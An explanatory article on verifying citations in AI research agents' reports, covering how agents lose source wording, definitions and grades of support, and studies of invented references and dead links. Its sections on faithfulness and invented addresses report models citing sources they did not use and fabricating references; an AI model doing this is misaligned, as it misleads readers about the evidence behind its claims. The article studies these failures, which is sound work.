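# Tying Every Claim to a Quoted Source Passage: Citation Verification for AI Research Agents

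## What a research agent's citation promises

A research agent is an AI system that takes a question, plans its own web searches, reads pages over many steps and writes a report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity all offer one, usually under the name "deep research". *SearchArt* (2026) describes such products as language models with web access that plan, retrieve and combine evidence largely on their own. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "agent" for systems that choose their own next action, which excludes a chatbot that a person steers prompt by prompt. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists what the job involves beyond answering a short factual question: finding relevant sources, combining evidence across documents, backing claims with citations and organising the findings into a report.

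A citation is a mark in the report, usually a link, that points from a claim to a source. A claim is one checkable statement, and a sentence may contain several. Readers rely heavily on citations in these reports because a language model's false statements are as fluent as its true ones. Citation verification means checking whether the source supports the claim, which roughly means that a competent reader of the source would agree that the claim is true according to it. One proposal to speed this up is to store the exact source passage that each claim is based on. Even a report whose links all work may need these passages, depending on what happens to a source's words between the web page and the finished sentence.

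### From question to report

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the research agent to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search sends a query to a search engine and returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a short extract called a snippet. A fetch returns the text of the page at one address. After each action, the model receives everything gathered so far and picks the next action, until it stops and writes the report. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), research agents are increasingly converging on a loop of this kind, though they differ in speed and citation style.

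Larger systems split the loop among several agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the arrangement behind Claude's Research feature. A lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory, because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens (word fragments). It then starts subagents that search different parts of the question in parallel and send back condensed findings. The lead agent combines these and either starts more subagents or ends the search. The system adds citations only after the search ends, when a separate "CitationAgent" goes through the report and the documents to work out where each citation belongs.

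The exact wording of a source can drop out at nearly every one of these steps.

A research agent may run a search but never open the page, which Yu and colleagues call surface-level skimming. They had GPT-5 sort the errors of two agents on 100 tasks from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. It found skimming in 20 tasks for the agent built on GPT-5-mini and in 17 for the one built on MiroThinker-30B, an open-weight model. Skimming is sometimes hard to avoid, because websites' bot defences blocked 392 of the 4,666 steps that the MiroThinker agent took on those tasks. The shares may not carry over to long reports, since these were fact-finding tasks, but an agent that writes reports uses the same two tools and meets the same bot defences.

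When a fetch succeeds, the model has the full text of the page, or at least the part that a text parser can extract, which leaves out most video, images and interactive content. This is the only stage at which the model has all of the source's own words. A run may cover hundreds of pages, so the agent then has to condense them into notes. Anthropic calls compression the essence of search.

Notes are either copied passages or summaries, and Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*. They ran three leading open-source systems on 20 questions and sampled up to ten sentences per question from each component's output. A language model then judged each sentence against only the material that component had received. In AI-Q, Nvidia's system, 3.8% of sentences from copied passages failed this check, compared with 62.0% of sentences from summaries that combined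 all the pages a search returned.

That gap somewhat overstates the case for copying, because the two figures come from different tests. A copied passage fails only if cutting it out of its page removed context that it needed, whereas a summary sentence can also fail by losing a citation. Summarising is also not harmful in itself. MS-Agent, another of the three systems, summarises one page at a time, and only 0.9% of its summary sentences contained a mistake. Problems seem to start when a model merges several pages into one text. The automatic judge is also fallible, and matched human labels on 76% of a 50-sentence sample. But even a perfectly faithful summary is harder to check later, because a program can look up the source's exact words in the page, while somebody has to judge whether a paraphrase is faithful.

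A subagent then passes its notes to a lead agent, or a researcher component passes them to a writer, and each handover is another chance to reword them. Hirsch and colleagues and Anthropic both compare this to the game of telephone. Anthropic's partial remedy is to have subagents save certain results to files and pass along only a reference, so that the coordinator does not have to retell them. In long runs, agents also summarise finished phases of work before starting the next, which condenses the notes further. Mistakes are passed on with the notes, and Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, call it propagation when an agent bases a later step of its plan on something it got wrong earlier.

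At the drafting step, the model that writes the report can draw on its training as well as its notes. When the notes are too thin for a paragraph the outline calls for, the model may fill the gap from memory, an error that Yu and colleagues call synthesis hallucination. The resulting sentence appears beside the sourced ones and looks just like them.

### Placing the citations

Developers have two main ways of attaching citations. One is to keep an identifier attached to the evidence. In the system described in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026), reader agents extract snippets from documents and tag each one with a code computed from the document's web address. An aggregator merges the snippets into short reports, keeping the codes, and a writer turns the codes into a bibliography. Similarly, a prompt in *DAGent* (2026) asks for a brief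 explanation with document identifiers as citations. In both cases the identifier points to a whole document. If the snippet's wording changes along the way, the code in the final report still points to the right page but doesn't show where on the page to look.

The other way is to write first and cite afterwards, as Anthropic's CitationAgent does. Such a citation records a match that a model found between a finished sentence and a document. The match may be good, but the writing model may not have used that document.

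Either way, the agent can cite the wrong source for a true claim. Zhan and colleagues separate claims that nothing the agent read supports from claims that the cited document does not support, though another page the agent read may. The first kind calls for deleting the sentence, while the second may only need a better citation. In AI-Q, Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator, the component that assembles the report. Only about 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its input did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and giving it raw snippets instead of the researchers' notes raised the share of claims with a supporting citation by 5%. Because the gain was modest, the loss of source wording in the notes is probably only part of the problem.

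Nothing in the basic loop requires the finished sentence to be compared with the page. Ding and colleagues point out that search, memory and self-criticism do not by themselves guarantee that a citation has been independently checked. The prompt in *DAGent* requires the agent to go through a verification checklist, but before it writes the final answer, when the sentences that need checking do not exist yet. Some developers reward good citing. Citation quality makes up a fifth of the reward that Zhu and colleagues use to train their agent. Câmara and colleagues give 20% of their score to the share of claims that carry a citation and 10% to the share of citations that come with a verbatim excerpt, but a report could earn all of those points with excerpts that have little to do with its claims.

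### Quotations first, links later

Early systems quoted their sources word for word. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to answer questions using a text-based web browser. Besides searching, clicking and scrolling, the model could issue a "Quote" command. If the quoted text occurred on the current page, the software stored it with the page's title and domain name. When browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the question and the stored extracts, which let human raters judge the answer's accuracy without repeating the research. A year later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) described DeepMind's GopherCite, which wrote the claim first, then a document title and a supporting quotation. During the quotation, the software restricted the model's output to exact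 copies of retrieved text. Without this restriction, the largest model still copied perfectly about 75% of the time. Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee that the quotation was the model's actual reason for the claim, but they argued that a quotation lets people judge support faster and more precisely than a link to an entire web page. They contrasted this approach with Google's LaMDA, which showed only a web address.

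Most commercial products cite sources as LaMDA did, by giving the reader only an address. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that extracts citations from research agents' reports, where they appear as numbered references, footnotes and several styles of web link. One exception is Anthropic's Citations API, a service for developers that returns the character position of the supporting text in a source document. Methods of quoting have also advanced since GopherCite.

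### The chain behind a citation

To put a citation after a claim is to vouch for four things, which hang together like the links of a chain:

1. The source exists. Somebody published the work that the report names.
2. The address opens.
3. The page is on topic.
4. A passage on the page supports the claim.

Each link can break separately. A real article may have moved, leaving its old address dead, and a working address may open a publisher's home page even though the article named in the report never existed. Onweller and colleagues test the last three links, which they describe as increasingly difficult. To test the address, their software requests the page and records whether any content comes back. To test the topic, a language model compares the claim with the first 5,000 characters of the source. To test the support, a model checks the claim's facts, numbers and dates against the source,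 and fails the claim if the source contradicts it, omits it or leaves it uncertain. The agents they tested did much worse on the support test than on the other two.

A reader who doesn't click on a citation sees almost none of this, only a small number or a website's name, and perhaps a title, which suggest that a source exists. Clicking shows whether the address opens, and the headline and first screen of text usually show whether the page is on topic. A few seconds of checking therefore cover at most the first three links, and the first only loosely, because a page that opens may not be the work the report describes.

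To check the fourth link, the reader has to find the relevant, unmarked passage on a page that may run to thousands of words, then compare it with the claim. A reader who finds a supporting passage can stop, but one who suspects that there is none has to go through the whole page to be sure. It is also often unclear which sentences a citation covers. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a paragraph to all the uncited sentences before it, which fits common practice, but a human reader has to guess.

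An invented example shows the two texts that such a reader would have to compare. The drug, the trial and the page are all made up. A research agent's report contains this sentence:

> A trial of 412 patients showed that the drug cuts relapse by 30% and improves survival [3].

The page behind the citation reads:

> Among 412 patients, relapse fell from 40% to 28% in those who completed the full course; the trial was not designed to test survival.

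## What it means for a source to support a claim

Whether the invented page supports the invented sentence depends on what "support" means. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed that a statement is attributable to a source if a generic reader would affirm "According to the source, [statement]." Much later work has built on this definition.

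More formally, let s be a statement, t the time at which someone makes it, and P a set of passages from a larger collection such as the web. The pair (s, t) is attributable to P if and only if a generic reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s." The time matters because the truth of a statement like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" depends on when someone makes it.

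The test only works on a statement that makes sense by itself, and sentences often don't. In one of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, a user asks a chatbot how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and it answers "he was 25 years old". Before checking this, the reader has to expand it into "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A passage that gives his birth date, 25 February 1943, and the album's release in November 1968 supports the expanded statement, although it never gives his age. (It does contain the number 25, but only as the day of the month on which he was born.)

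Rashkin and colleagues hid the source until annotators had interpreted the statement, because people who can see the source tend to use it to fill gaps in the statement.

Researchers often replace the human reader with a program that tests for entailment. A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is true. This comes close to the "according to" test, but a claim can pass either test and fail the other.

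Some statements that most readers would accept fail a test of strict entailment. For example, a passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement being checked is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the passage does not include the fact that these three films make up the trilogy. Readers who already know this will probably affirm the statement, but others may hesitate.

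A passage can also entail a statement that a careful reader would reject. If a page reports that a drug helped three patients and harmed twenty, it entails that the drug helped some patients, but the page's author would hardly accept that as a summary. Rashkin and colleagues count a statement as not fully attributable if it is misleadingly worded or leaves out important context. Their instructions include a question taken from the ethics handbook of NPR, the American radio network, about whether the source would agree with the interpretation.

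Human readers sometimes disagree about whether a source supports a claim. Across four datasets, pairs of trained annotators agreed on attribution in 88% to 92% of cases. They were more lenient than two of the paper's authors, who judged a smaller sample. For instance, unlike the authors, the annotators accepted a passage as support for the statement that John Mayer had created a charity, even though the passage gives only the founder's surname where it describes the founding.

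### Grades of support

A statement either passes or fails Rashkin and colleagues' test, and one unsupported detail is enough to fail it. If a page gives only the year the New York subway opened, 1904, the statement that it opened "in late 1904" fails, just as a wholly invented statement would.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared 45 question-answering systems using three grades of support. A sentence has full support (scored 1) if the passage confirms everything in it, partial support (0.5) if the passage confirms only some of it, and no support (0) if the passage confirms none of it.

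A three-grade scale still puts a page that doesn't address the claim in the same class as one that contradicts it. AttrScore, an evaluation method described in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025), has separate labels for claims that go beyond the source and claims that contradict it. A researcher has reason to look for a better source if the page doesn't address the claim, but to doubt the claim itself if the page contradicts it. A useful scale therefore has four grades: full, partial, none and contradicted.

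Partial support is the hardest of these grades to apply, since it covers everything from a sentence with one unsupported adjective to a sentence in which only a name is supported. Thakur and colleagues had people and OpenAI's GPT-4o separately grade the same 6,742 sentence-passage pairs, and the grades matched in only 56% of cases. GPT-4o gave "partial" 2,421 times and the human judges 1,652 times, while the humans gave "none" almost twice as often as GPT-4o. The humans were not necessarily right, because another human judge who reassessed a sample of the disagreements agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original judges.

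Grading each part of a sentence separately makes the result easier to check and act on. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a model that pairs each part of a claim with a stretch of the source and labels the pair a match, a mismatch or not found. If a claim fails, the model also names the type of error, such as an exaggerated number, a reversed negation or an inflated scope.

### The invented sentence, part by part

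The same method works for the report's sentence about the drug: "A trial of 412 patients showed that the drug cuts relapse by 30% and improves survival."

| Part of the claim | Words on the page | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The trial had 412 patients | "Among 412 patients" | Full |
| Relapse fell by 30% | "relapse fell from 40% to 28%" | Full, by calculation |
| The fall applies to patients in general | "in those who completed the full course" | Partial: the claim widens the scope |
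| The drug improves survival | "the trial was not designed to test survival" | None |

The 30% figure is not on the page, but it follows from the two figures that are: (40 − 28) / 40 = 0.30. This is a relative reduction. The absolute reduction is 12 percentage points, so a reader who takes "by 30%" to mean 30 percentage points will understand a claim that the page contradicts. Writing "by 30%, from 40% to 28%" removes the ambiguity.

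The missing condition is easy to overlook because every word that remains in the sentence has some basis on the page. Yet it could change the result substantially. If only half of the 412 patients completed the course and the other half relapsed at the old rate of 40%, the relapse rate for all patients would be 34%. That is a reduction of 15%, half the claimed reduction. The page does not give the number who dropped out, so readers cannot calculate the real figure from it.

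The survival claim gets "none" rather than "contradicted" because a trial not designed to test survival leaves open whether the drug improves it. If the page reported that survival was the same with and without the drug, the grade would be "contradicted". The grade of "none" is a close call, though, because the word "showed" credits the trial with a finding it was not designed to make.

The sentence as a whole has partial support, so it fails Rashkin and colleagues' yes-or-no test. The page would fully support this version: "In a trial of 412 patients, relapse fell by 30%, from 40% to 28%, among those who completed the full course."

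Splitting a sentence into parts and checking each one can miss errors in how the parts fit together. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whole summaries of news articles, because two statements that are each faithful to an article can misrepresent it when combined, for example by putting events in the wrong order. After grading the parts, a checker should therefore reread the whole sentence.

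### A supported claim can be false

The "according to" test does not assess whether the source is right. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to ignore whether the source was correct or trustworthy and to leave that for a separate assessment. If a web page gives the wrong year for a treaty and an agent copies the year accurately, the agent's claim is fully supported but false.

A claim can also be true without being supported by its source. One answer in Rashkin and colleagues' data describes "You'll Never Walk Alone" as a show tune from the 1945 musical "Carousel". The year is correct, but the source passage, which is about Liverpool football club, mentions the musical without dating it, so the annotators rightly marked the answer as not attributable to it.

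In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) criticise citation checks of research agents' reports for treating a source's support for a claim as if it were scientific consensus. The source may be outdated or disputed, or the agent may have picked it because it agreed with the claim. The researchers propose checking each claim against the wider literature instead.

That is a better test of truth, but it is much harder to carry out. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims from reports in their own fields, and hid among them some claims whose correct verdict was already known, four-fifths of which contained a planted error. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, though their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI checkers. Checking whether a source supports a claim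 requires a careful reading of two texts, not a survey of a field, but how much the result shows about the world depends on how reliable the source is.

### A supporting source may not be the one the model used

A cited page can also support a claim that the model didn't take from it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document was also among those the system retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that confirms it. The citation looks the same to the reader whether the model took the answer from the page or produced it from training and then looked for a page that agreed.

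Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, measured the difference by hiding parts of a model's input. They worked with models that accept text, images, audio and video, and divided each input into units: a passage, an image, or about a second of sound or video. They kept the model's response fixed and calculated how probable it was under the model, first with the full input and then with some units replaced by blanks of the same length, such as silence or black frames. The loss from hiding a set of units H is

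Δ(H) = (1/T) × [log P(y | x) − log P(y | x without H)],

where x is the input and y is the response, which has T tokens. A large loss means that the model relied on the hidden units. To allow for the amount of input hidden, Yan and colleagues subtracted the loss from hiding the same number of units at random.

They then compared the units that the model cited, when prompted to give a citation after each sentence, with an equal number chosen by their own method, OmniTrace. OmniTrace picks the units that received the most attention, which is the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it writes. With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open-weight model, hiding OmniTrace's units had 3.1 times as much effect as hiding the cited units for audio, and 1.7 times as much for documents. For video, the effects were about the same. Of 120 audio responses that cited a time span, 32 repeated the example span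 in the instructions, so those citations had clearly not come from the recording.

The result varied between models. With MiniCPM-o 4.5, the audio that the model cited again mattered less than the audio OmniTrace chose, but the video and document units that the model cited mattered more than OmniTrace's choices. This may be partly because OmniTrace works poorly on that model. For documents, the units OmniTrace chose had only about a quarter of the effect of units found by hiding parts of the input and measuring the loss directly. The safest conclusion is that a model's citations are an unreliable record of what it used, and that the size of the error depends on the model and the material.

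Wallat and colleagues tested faithfulness by planting text. They took short phrases for which Command R+, a model built for answering with citations, had cited a document, and added each phrase to the end of a different document. The model cited the altered document for the phrase in 12% of cases when that document was chosen at random, and in 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before. The model often seems to have cited by matching words. But the test covered one model and used planted phrases, so it does not show that 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), which examines a model's internal workings, also found that decisions to cite rely heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same entity appears in both texts.

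Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) give a more direct estimate in *Cited but Unused*. They replaced a fact in the retrieved passages, such as a date, with a false one and asked the question again. If the model gave the original fact instead of the false one, it had answered from memory rather than from the passages. Across six small open-weight models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that could be classified came from memory, and the four larger models attached citations to nearly all of these. The rate depends on how wrong the false date is. For one model, it was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century, so in some of these cases the model may have sensibly ignored an absurd date.

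Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic entailment checks could not distinguish claims made from memory from claims that used the passages. They attributed this to the nature of the check, since a model that answers from memory will cite a page that agrees with it. That is true of ordinary pages, but the cited passages in their experiment contained the false date, so a competent support check should have caught every answer that gave the original one. The failure is therefore stronger evidence about the entailment programs than about support checking in general.

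A reliable page that names Berlin as the capital of Germany is evidence for that claim, whatever the model did before citing it. Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage cannot confirm a claim the model did not derive from it, but this seems too strong for a reader checking a single claim. Faithfulness matters more when a question is disputed. A model that starts from its own answer and searches for support can usually find some page that supports it, and a support check will pass that page without showing how many others contradict the answer.

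### Claims without a matching sentence

The definition is hardest to apply when no sentence in the source restates the claim, but it still indicates what evidence would be enough in each of the following cases.

Sums and comparisons often need several passages. Rashkin and colleagues allow for this by letting P be a set and permitting arithmetic over its members. The evidence for a sum should include a passage for every number and the calculation. A comparison also needs a reason to think the numbers measure the same thing. Suppose a second trial found that another drug reduced relapse by 20%. The two trials together support "relapse fell by 30% in one trial and by 20% in the other". To support "the first drug works better", the sources would also have to show that the trials enrolled similar patients and counted relapses in the same way over the same period. A claim that something is the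 largest or the first needs either a source that ranks all the candidates or a complete list of them.

A judge who looks at one passage at a time will unfairly mark down claims that draw on several. Thakur and colleagues graded only the first passage cited for each sentence, to save money, so a sum that used figures from two pages could not be graded as fully supported. *MMLongCite* (2025), a benchmark for models that read long inputs of text and images, instead tests whether all the sources cited for a statement support it together. It then removes each source in turn and counts it as necessary only if the remaining ones no longer support the statement. This identifies superfluous citations, but it also penalises corroboration. If two independent pages report the same figure, the statement is still supported when either is removed, so the test counts neither as necessary.

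A page that doesn't mention children does not support a claim of absence such as "no trial has tested the drug in children". "A search found no trial in children" describes only the search, so a record of the search terms, databases and date supports it. The stronger claim that no trial exists needs a source that makes the claim itself, such as a recent systematic review that looked for trials in children and found none, or a demonstrably complete register. Both claims should carry a date, since a trial may start later.

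Summaries tend to drop hedges, so "may reduce relapse" becomes "reduces relapse". The stronger version fails Rashkin and colleagues' standard, under which even a slight change of detail counts against a statement. A claim can be no stronger than the passage quoted for it. The passage also has to be long enough to include the qualification, which authors often put in a later sentence or in a section on limitations. In the invented example, a quotation that stopped at "relapse fell from 40% to 28%" would leave out the condition about completing the course, and the report's figure would appear fully supported.

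Authors also state views in order to reject them. A page might read, "Some clinics advertise that the drug improves survival. No trial has shown this." A program that searched for "the drug improves survival" would find those words, but nobody who had read both sentences would say that, according to the page, the drug improves survival. The page supports the claim that some clinics advertise this benefit, and it contradicts the claim that a trial has shown it. A checker therefore needs enough of the surrounding text to see whether the author endorses the view.

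Whether a secondary source, such as a newspaper article about the trial, supports a sentence depends on whom the sentence credits. If the article reports that relapse fell by 30%, it is enough to support "the newspaper reported that relapse fell by 30%". It is weaker evidence for "the trial found that relapse fell by 30%", because the journalist may have dropped the same condition that the research agent did. To credit the finding to the trial, the agent should have a passage from the trial's own publication. If it has read only the article, it should cite the article and make clear that the finding is second-hand.

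## Invented references and dead links

Some citations do not lead to a source that a checker can grade the claim against. An invented reference names a work or an address that never existed. A dead link is an address that does not open, whether or not it once did. Invented addresses are usually dead links, but many dead links once led to real pages that their owners have moved or deleted.

### How a model writes a reference that does not exist

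A language model writes a reference as it writes any other text, by repeatedly picking a token that is likely to follow the text so far. References have a very regular form (surnames, a year, a title, a journal, some numbers), so a model trained on millions of them can reproduce it even if it retains little about a particular work. If thousands of papers cite a work, its real title is probably the likeliest continuation. For an obscure work, the likeliest continuation may be a plausible title that doesn't exist, and nothing in the process marks it as invented.

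Tests of models without search fit this account. *GhostCite* (2026) describes a benchmark on which 13 models invented between 14% and 95% of their citations. The models repeated well-known titles from run to run but were more likely to invent citations to less prominent works. The share of invented citations rose from 28% for publications dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025, probably because the training data contained little from the later years. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), models get titles right most often and DOIs, the registered identifiers of scholarly works, least often. Models can infer a likely title from the topic, but not the arbitrary digits in a DOI.

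Invented references can look ordinary. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a news article from a University of Minnesota research centre, describes a 2025 surgery paper in which 60% of the 30 references were invented. The invented references all fitted the paper's narrow topic and listed real urologists as authors.

A system's search results may include the right address, but in many designs the model still writes out the address itself. Web addresses often combine a site's name, a date and words from a headline, so a model can compose one that looks right. It may do so because the agent never opened a page for the claim, or because the agent's notes no longer include the address. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) suspect that agents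 also blend the addresses of several retrieved pages, though they could not inspect the commercial systems to confirm this. They propose allowing an agent to cite only addresses it has visited, much as WebGPT did.

### Invented, moved or blocked

When a program requests a page, the server replies with a status code. 200 means success, 404 means the server has no page at that address, and 403 means it refuses the request. An address that returns 404 may or may not have once had a page, so Rao and colleagues look up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. They count the address as stale if the archive has a copy and as invented if it doesn't.

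A stale link is a less serious fault than an invented one. The reader can open the archived copy, which may fully support the claim. Stale links are also common. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that 25% of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible. An invented address has no archived copy. If the model only got the address wrong, the article may still exist elsewhere, but the reader has to find it.

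When a site refuses a request with a 403 reply, the link is often fine, since many academic publishers block programs but admit people. Rao and colleagues therefore didn't count 403 replies as failures. To test this decision, they retried 383 such addresses in a real browser run by software and classed 99.7% as "not dead". But only 16% showed the page itself, and the rest showed a paywall or a block. A site may show the same block for an address that never existed, so the test confirms that the sites are running but not that the articles are there.

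### How often research agents invent addresses

Rao and colleagues applied the archive test to ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, using reports that the systems had written on 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Two of the ten were research agents. The other eight were models that answer after a simpler search. Together they gave 23,269 addresses. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of the addresses did not open, and 3.0% to 13.3% counted as invented. Half of the systems show the pattern:

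| System | Addresses | Did not open | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research (agent) | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research (agent) | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |

Rao and colleagues report that, in the pooled results, research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses and the simpler systems invented 4.8%. But Google's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' addresses, so the agents' pooled figure mostly reflects one product. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than six of the eight simpler systems, including all four of OpenAI's own. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about research agents as a class, and the design of the individual product seems to matter more. The number of addresses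 also matters to the reader. Google's agent gave 113 per question, about 15 of them invented, while OpenAI's agent invented one or two per report.

None of the roughly 109 dead addresses from OpenAI's four simpler systems had an archived copy. A system that copied addresses from search results would occasionally cite a page that had since disappeared, so these models were probably generating the addresses themselves.

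Rao and colleagues seem too confident in calling their rates of invention lower bounds. Their program counted timeouts and connection errors as failures, so a real page would count as invented if it failed to respond and the archive had never saved it. When they used a browser to retry a sample of addresses that had given connection errors, about half belonged to working sites. The rates could also be too low, because some of the excluded addresses that returned 403 errors may be invented. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may do better or worse.

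A second, larger set contained 168,021 addresses from three models answering experts' questions in 32 fields. Overall, 8.2% of the addresses failed, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Rao and colleagues took these addresses from the search tools' output, not from the written answers, so the failures probably reflect dead pages in search indexes more than invented addresses.

For the correction step, the researchers gave the same three models a tool called urlhealth, which reports whether an address opens and, after a 404, whether the archive has a copy. The models could check their citations and replace bad ones over several rounds. On 435 questions, the share of addresses that the tool confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20%, mainly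 because of blocks, paywalls and timeouts. When the researchers retried a sample of these in a browser, 11% were dead, which suggests that another 1% to 2% of all addresses did not open.

Access to the tool did not guarantee working links. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged, for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final addresses were still broken. The experiment measured only whether addresses opened, not whether the replacement pages supported the claims.

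### Invented references in published papers

Researchers who use AI tools carry invented references into their own papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. The first three hold preprints, which authors post before peer review. PubMed Central holds published biomedical papers, and the researchers took a 10% sample of these.

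Zhao and colleagues first searched for each title in two large scholarly databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove references to non-academic items and repair badly extracted titles, and matched more of the remaining references through Google Scholar. Some real works still went unmatched, as they had before chatbots existed. The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply, and they attribute the excess over the earlier level to language models.

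By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. The 2025 total of 146,932 invented references is a statistical estimate that adds up this excess and assumes the trend to August continued through December. The steepest growth began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay may reflect the arrival of AI search and research agents, but they did not test this.

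In a letter to The Lancet, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues looked for individual invented references instead. HealthDay (2026) reported that they checked 97.1 million references from 2.47 million papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection, dated from January 2023 to February 2026. According to CIDRAP, software compared each reference with the database record for its identifier, filtered out likely false alarms and searched four databases for the rest. It classed a reference as fabricated only if none of the four had it, and was right about 91% of the references it classed this way.

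The audit found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the first number as 4,406. This is apparently a misprint, since *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, a release from the University of Eastern Finland, whose researchers took part in the audit, gives 4,046. Press accounts also mix two rates. "One in 277" is the share of papers in early 2026 with at least one invented reference, or 36 per 10,000. The figure of 56.9 per 10,000 papers for the same weeks must be the rate of invented references, because some papers contain several.

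Over the whole period, Topaz and colleagues found one invented reference in every 24,000 they checked. Zhao and colleagues' August 2025 estimate for PubMed Central is one in 370, about 65 times as high. Both figures come from the same archive, so preprints cannot explain the gap. Timing explains some of it, since Topaz's period starts in 2023, when invented references were rare. By the end of 2025, the Lancet audit found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. At about 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.013% of references, still a twentieth of Zhao's rate.

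Much of the remaining gap probably comes from which references Topaz and colleagues checked. They kept only those with a PubMed identifier, a number that PubMed assigns to each article it lists, and this excluded 23% of the total. Nonexistent works have no such number, so invented references could enter the audit only if they carried another article's number. Some do, as in an early test described by Rao and colleagues, in which ChatGPT gave five nonexistent titles with PubMed identifiers that led to unrelated papers. Invented references with no number were excluded. If all the references in Zhao's estimate were in the excluded group, they would make up only about 1.2% of that group, so the exclusion could account for the entire remaining gap.

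Topaz and colleagues identify particular references as invented, so they exclude doubtful cases and miss some inventions. Zhao and colleagues instead estimate a total from the excess of unmatched references, which lets them count cases that nobody could prove one by one. They assume that the unmatched rate would otherwise have stayed flat. If authors now cite more works that the databases list late or never, some of the excess references are real. Still, arXiv subfields with more signs of AI writing in their abstracts also had higher rates (a correlation of 0.44), as one would expect if language models were the main cause. Topaz's count is best taken as a minimum, and Zhao's as a rougher estimate of the total.

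Existing safeguards catch few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also found that 85.3% of the invented references in bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal versions. Retraction Watch reports that publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers in the Lancet audit. Some venues have begun to impose penalties. According to *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), the chairs of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, rejected 647 submissions without review for fabricated references. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that arXiv has introduced initial sanctions for AI-related errors.

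### KPMG's 45 citations

Outside science, citations are often less complete, which makes it harder to tell an invented source from a badly described one. In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on customer service and AI agents. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text and faulty citations, later checked all 45 of the report's citations. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* reports that its investigators judged only five accurate, matched another 28 to real sources despite altered titles or other false details, and could not trace the remaining 12.

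Most of the identified faults were titles that match no source, but this does not mean that KPMG cited 40 sources that never existed. For example, one citation credits the railway company JR East with "AI in Mobility-as-a-Service Applications", and the closest match is a 2019 press release headed "JR East Joins MaaS Alliance". GPTZero put 16 of the 45 citations in its "hallucination" category. It was fairly lenient, since three of the five citations it accepted had a wrong year or author.

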